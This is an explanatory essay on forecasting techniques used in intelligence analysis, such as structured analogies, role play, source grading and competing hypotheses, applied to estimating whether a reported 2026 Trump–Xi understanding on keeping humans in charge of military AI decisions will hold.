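Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020) report in *Superforecasting reality check* that training in structured analogies also improved forecasts. Litsiou worked on both studies, so they are not entirely independent. The results also may not carry over to rival states, which have much more to hide than a city planning a leisure centre.

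A forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015 used questions closer to those that officials face. In a 2016 paper, Welton Chang and three colleagues reported that volunteers with less than an hour of training forecast world events 6 to 11 per cent more accurately than volunteers with none. The training covered looking for comparable past cases along with other techniques, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the analogies.

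Experts are not always as close to guessing as they were on Green and Armstrong's eight conflicts. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes published an analysis of 1,514 forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts who made the forecasts were good at telling which events would happen, and if anything were too cautious. Barnes had been a manager in their unit, and many of their questions were probably easier than those about the eight conflicts. Still, the study shows that an agency can record its forecasts and score them later. That would provide a success rate, which famous cases such as Cuba and Iraq can't.

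### Acting out the conflict

Thinking about a conflict from each party's point of view produced predictions close to chance in a 2011 paper by Green and Armstrong, although people often advise officials to put themselves in a rival's shoes. Across nine conflicts, students at a naval postgraduate school who used this method predicted 31 per cent of decisions correctly, and undergraduates who used it predicted 33 per cent.

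Having people act out the conflict worked much better. In a 2002 study, Green had students play the opposing parties in six conflicts and negotiate, then used their decision as his forecast. These forecasts were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for game theorists and 28 per cent for students who only read descriptions of the conflicts. Across the nine conflicts in the later paper, role-playing groups were right 60 per cent of the time. A likely reason is that each side in a conflict responds to the other several times, and a person thinking alone loses track after a few moves.

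Role play has some of the same limits as structured analogies. Green ran the tests himself, used few conflicts, and already knew their outcomes when he wrote the materials. Reading a secretive rival raises a harder problem, because before anyone can stage a meeting of the Chinese leadership, somebody has to write down what the player acting as Xi Jinping wants, and that is what the officials were trying to find out.

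Officials could run the exercise twice, once with a Xi who is determined to take Taiwan and once with a Xi who prefers to keep threatening it, and see which version behaves more like the real one. This would test a theory they already had about Xi, but they could not use it to discover a goal they had never thought of.

### Known, unclear and presumed

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt set out a procedure for officials who have little time in a crisis and no forecasting administrator. The officials first separate what is known about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume. They then list the likenesses and differences between the present and each analogy raised. They also trace the issue back to its beginning, because people who ask only "What's the problem?" tend to miss how it arose.

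Neustadt and May test a presumption by asking what new information would change the minds of those who hold it. They borrowed the question from Russell Alexander, a public health professor, who put it to American officials in 1976 when they were deciding whether to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. The epidemic never came. In 2002 the CIA's nuclear specialists would have found the same question about Iraq awkward to answer, because almost nothing could have changed their minds.

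First sorting beliefs into known, unclear and presumed also reduces the influence of an analogy. In the Curveball case, officials knew that an Iraqi engineer had described factories on trucks. It was unclear whether he had worked on them. Officials presumed that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons because he had done so before. Someone who listed these separately would have seen that the comparison with 1991 supported only that presumption.

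Neustadt and May illustrated their procedure with cases whose outcomes they knew, and did not test it in experiments. The debate over Vietnam is a reason to doubt the procedure, since Ball's list of differences from Korea did not change his colleagues' minds. Such lists may be more helpful to people who have not yet made up their minds.

### Rules for describing sources

After the failure over Iraq, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued rules on how analysts must present their evidence. Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires them to cite their sources and describe what affects each one's quality. It also encourages a *source summary statement*, a short account of how strong the evidence is as a whole and which sources matter most to the conclusions. Directive 203 requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and use standard terms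 for probability, such as "likely" for 55 to 80 per cent.

If the October 2002 estimate had included a summary of its sources, senators could have seen how much the judgment on germ factories depended on the source called Curveball, but the summary would not have revealed that he was lying.

There is less evidence that such rules make judgments more accurate. Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues found in 2019 that people who graded reports against Directive 203 often disagreed, although the average of a few people's grades was reasonably reliable. An agency can use such averages to check its own work, but the finding does not show that reports with high grades are right more often.

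NATO countries have long used a simpler system. An officer grades the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) and the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), using F or 6 when there is no basis for judging. The two grades are separate because an honest source can pass on a false rumour, as Virgil Tilea may have done in 1939, and a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth.

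In practice, people find it hard to grade a source's reliability (the letter) separately from the information's credibility (the number). A 1968 US Army study found that most reports received matching grades, such as B2. More recently, Mandel and colleagues ran two experiments, with 25 and 27 professional analysts, asking how likely information was to be accurate given different combinations of grades. The analysts mostly used the grades as intended, giving higher probabilities to better ones. When the letter and the number conflicted, though, they agreed less with one another and were less consistent when they judged the same combination again. The system therefore works worst for a reliable source with an improbable story, which is roughly how Ashraf Marwan's warning of war looked to Israel's military intelligence chief in October 1973.

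### Competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed *analysis of competing hypotheses* to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports the explanation they favour. The analyst writes several hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis does not help the analyst choose between them. The analyst then tries to reject hypotheses, and keeps the one with the least evidence against it.

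In December 2002, such a table would have included a column for "Curveball is a fabricator", and most of the reasons CIA officials gave for believing him would have fit that hypothesis almost as well as the hypothesis that he was telling the truth.

Tests of Heuer's method have been discouraging. In 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues asked 24 people to judge what had caused an explosion on an American battleship. The method reduced the tendency to favour evidence for an initial belief, but only among participants with no experience of intelligence analysis. In 2018, Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts recently trained in the method with untrained colleagues. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probability estimates were slightly less accurate.

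The researchers also adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged the analysts' answers. Together, these steps cut the average error by 61 per cent. An agency could do both in a spreadsheet, provided its analysts wrote down their probabilities before hearing one another's.

This experiment gave the analysts their hypotheses and all the figures they needed to calculate a correct answer. In real work, much of the difficulty is thinking of the right hypothesis. Heuer's method might have been valuable in 2002 if it had made someone list the hypothesis that Saddam had disarmed but wanted to look armed. The experiment could not have measured that benefit. The method's real flaw is that it can lead analysts to count weak and strong evidence equally. They can avoid this by estimating a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence.

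### What Trump and Xi agreed

Several of these methods can be tried on the question of whether a recent understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping about military AI will hold. The two met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions."

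The evidence for the agreement on military AI is thin. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* all report the same interview with Bessent. He was well placed to know, since The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* places him beside Trump at the start of the talks. But he is the lead American official on relations with China and presented the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements. On the NATO scale, one analyst could reasonably grade his account B2 and another C3.

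Other statements support part of it. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" but did not say in that remark what they were (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on the state news agency Xinhua. He did not mention armed forces in that passage. A Chinese leader might say this whether or not he had made a military promise, so it is very weak evidence either way.

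VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought. The leaders could evidently put a shared position in writing when they wanted to, which makes the omission of military AI more significant.

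In Neustadt and May's terms, it is known that Bessent described an agreement and that both presidents favour human control of AI in general. It is unclear whether Xi accepted Bessent's wording and what counts as a major military action. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. People who call the arrangement a deal presume that both leaders meant to restrict their armed forces.

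The history of the talks gives little reason for that presumption. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to discuss the risks of AI, and officials met in Geneva about six months later. The Americans wanted to talk about misuse and the Chinese about export controls, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). Officials had described the meeting as the first of several, but no others took place. When Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as an area for cooperation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in May 2026 that no further discussions had followed.

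CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. Bessent described plans for the channel again on 10 November, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether it was working.

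### Three earlier pledges

Before comparing the understanding with earlier ones, an analyst has to decide what would count as keeping it. If the two leaders meant only that a person must decide to start a war, the understanding will almost certainly hold, because both governments would want that anyway. If they meant that a person must take part in every military decision an AI system makes, it may already have failed, since a Patriot air-defence battery can fire automatically unless its crew stops it. A more useful question between these two is whether officers in both countries will approve each major attack that an AI system proposes, in both secret and public operations, until the end of 2029.

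The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned states from developing or keeping biological weapons, which the United States had renounced in 1969, but it had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed, and soon afterwards secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992. Software that chooses targets is easy to hide, as a germ laboratory is.

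In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. The security company FireEye later reported far fewer intrusions by suspected Chinese groups, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. In November 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China was violating the agreement. This case involves the same two countries and the same Chinese leader. But Xi made his promise under threat of American sanctions, and companies that lost secrets could investigate and complain.

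In 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House wording quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The agreement followed months of reported resistance, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). Nobody has publicly reported a breach in the two years since. The subject is very close to the case at hand, but neither leader is likely to have wanted a machine to make that decision, so the promise has probably been easy to keep.

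Keeping a person in charge of conventional attacks could be a much greater disadvantage. The South China Morning Post reported in May that the US military has used AI extensively in the war with Iran. In September, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an enemy does. Waiting for an officer's approval would slow those decisions.

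| Precedent | Main likeness | Main difference | Outcome | Similarity (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Cheating is easy to hide | A binding treaty that banned a whole class of weapons | The Soviet Union cheated from the start | 4 |
| Cyber-espionage pledge, 2015 | The same countries and a promise by Xi | Victims could detect a breach | Partly kept at first, then broken | 6 |
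| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Human control of a military decision | Neither side wanted to automate it | No known breach in two years | 8 |

### A rough probability

Green and Armstrong's rule would take the outcome of the most similar case, which here is the nuclear statement, and forecast that the understanding will hold. The rule doesn't give a probability. To get one, an analyst could score how strongly each precedent suggests that both sides will comply for three years. She might give the biological weapons treaty 0, the cyber pledge 0.25 and the nuclear statement 0.9. Weighted by similarity, the average is

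(4 × 0 + 6 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.9) ÷ 18 ≈ 0.48

This 48 per cent is only an illustration, because the ratings and scores are guesses. Researchers also have not tested this way of averaging as they have Green and Armstrong's rule. A colleague who thought ease of cheating mattered more than subject matter might swap the 4 and the 8, which would reduce the result to 28 per cent.

The choice of precedents matters as much. The American and Soviet navies signed an agreement in 1972 to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. It worked well, and their officers met regularly. If the first analyst added this case with a similarity of 5 and a score of 0.9, her estimate would rise to 57 per cent. Several people should therefore list and rate cases separately, then average their answers. Until they do, "about even, and possibly well below" describes the evidence better than a single figure.

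The analyst should also decide now how to interpret three years without a known breach. Suppose the public would learn of a breach by the end of 2029 only one time in four, which is generous given how long the Soviet germ programme stayed secret. Her 48 per cent estimate that both countries will comply would then imply an 87 per cent chance of no known breach. If none was known by the end of 2029, she should raise her estimate only to about 55 per cent.

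She would learn more, and sooner, from a written promise from Beijing. She might put the chance that China publishes a specific commitment on military AI within six months at 40 per cent if the understanding is going to hold, and 20 per cent if it isn't. Publication should then raise her estimate that the understanding will hold to about 65 per cent, and silence should lower it to about 41 per cent. A published definition of a major military action would be more useful still, especially if it ruled out something that one of the armed forces was already planning.

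A working incident channel would be weaker evidence, because two governments might want to warn each other about accidents whether or not they meant to restrict their weapons. The rules for Hegseth's new command would be more direct evidence. If they allowed an AI system to choose and attack targets throughout a large operation without further approval, her estimate should fall sharply, even if Washington insisted that a general had been involved at the start.

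The understanding could also fail without anyone deciding to break it. Liao warned that commanders under the pressure of war may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless their governments define which decisions people must make. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each strike probably isn't making the decision. The best evidence of this would be records of how often officers rejected a recommendation and how long they took to respond, but neither military is likely to publish them.
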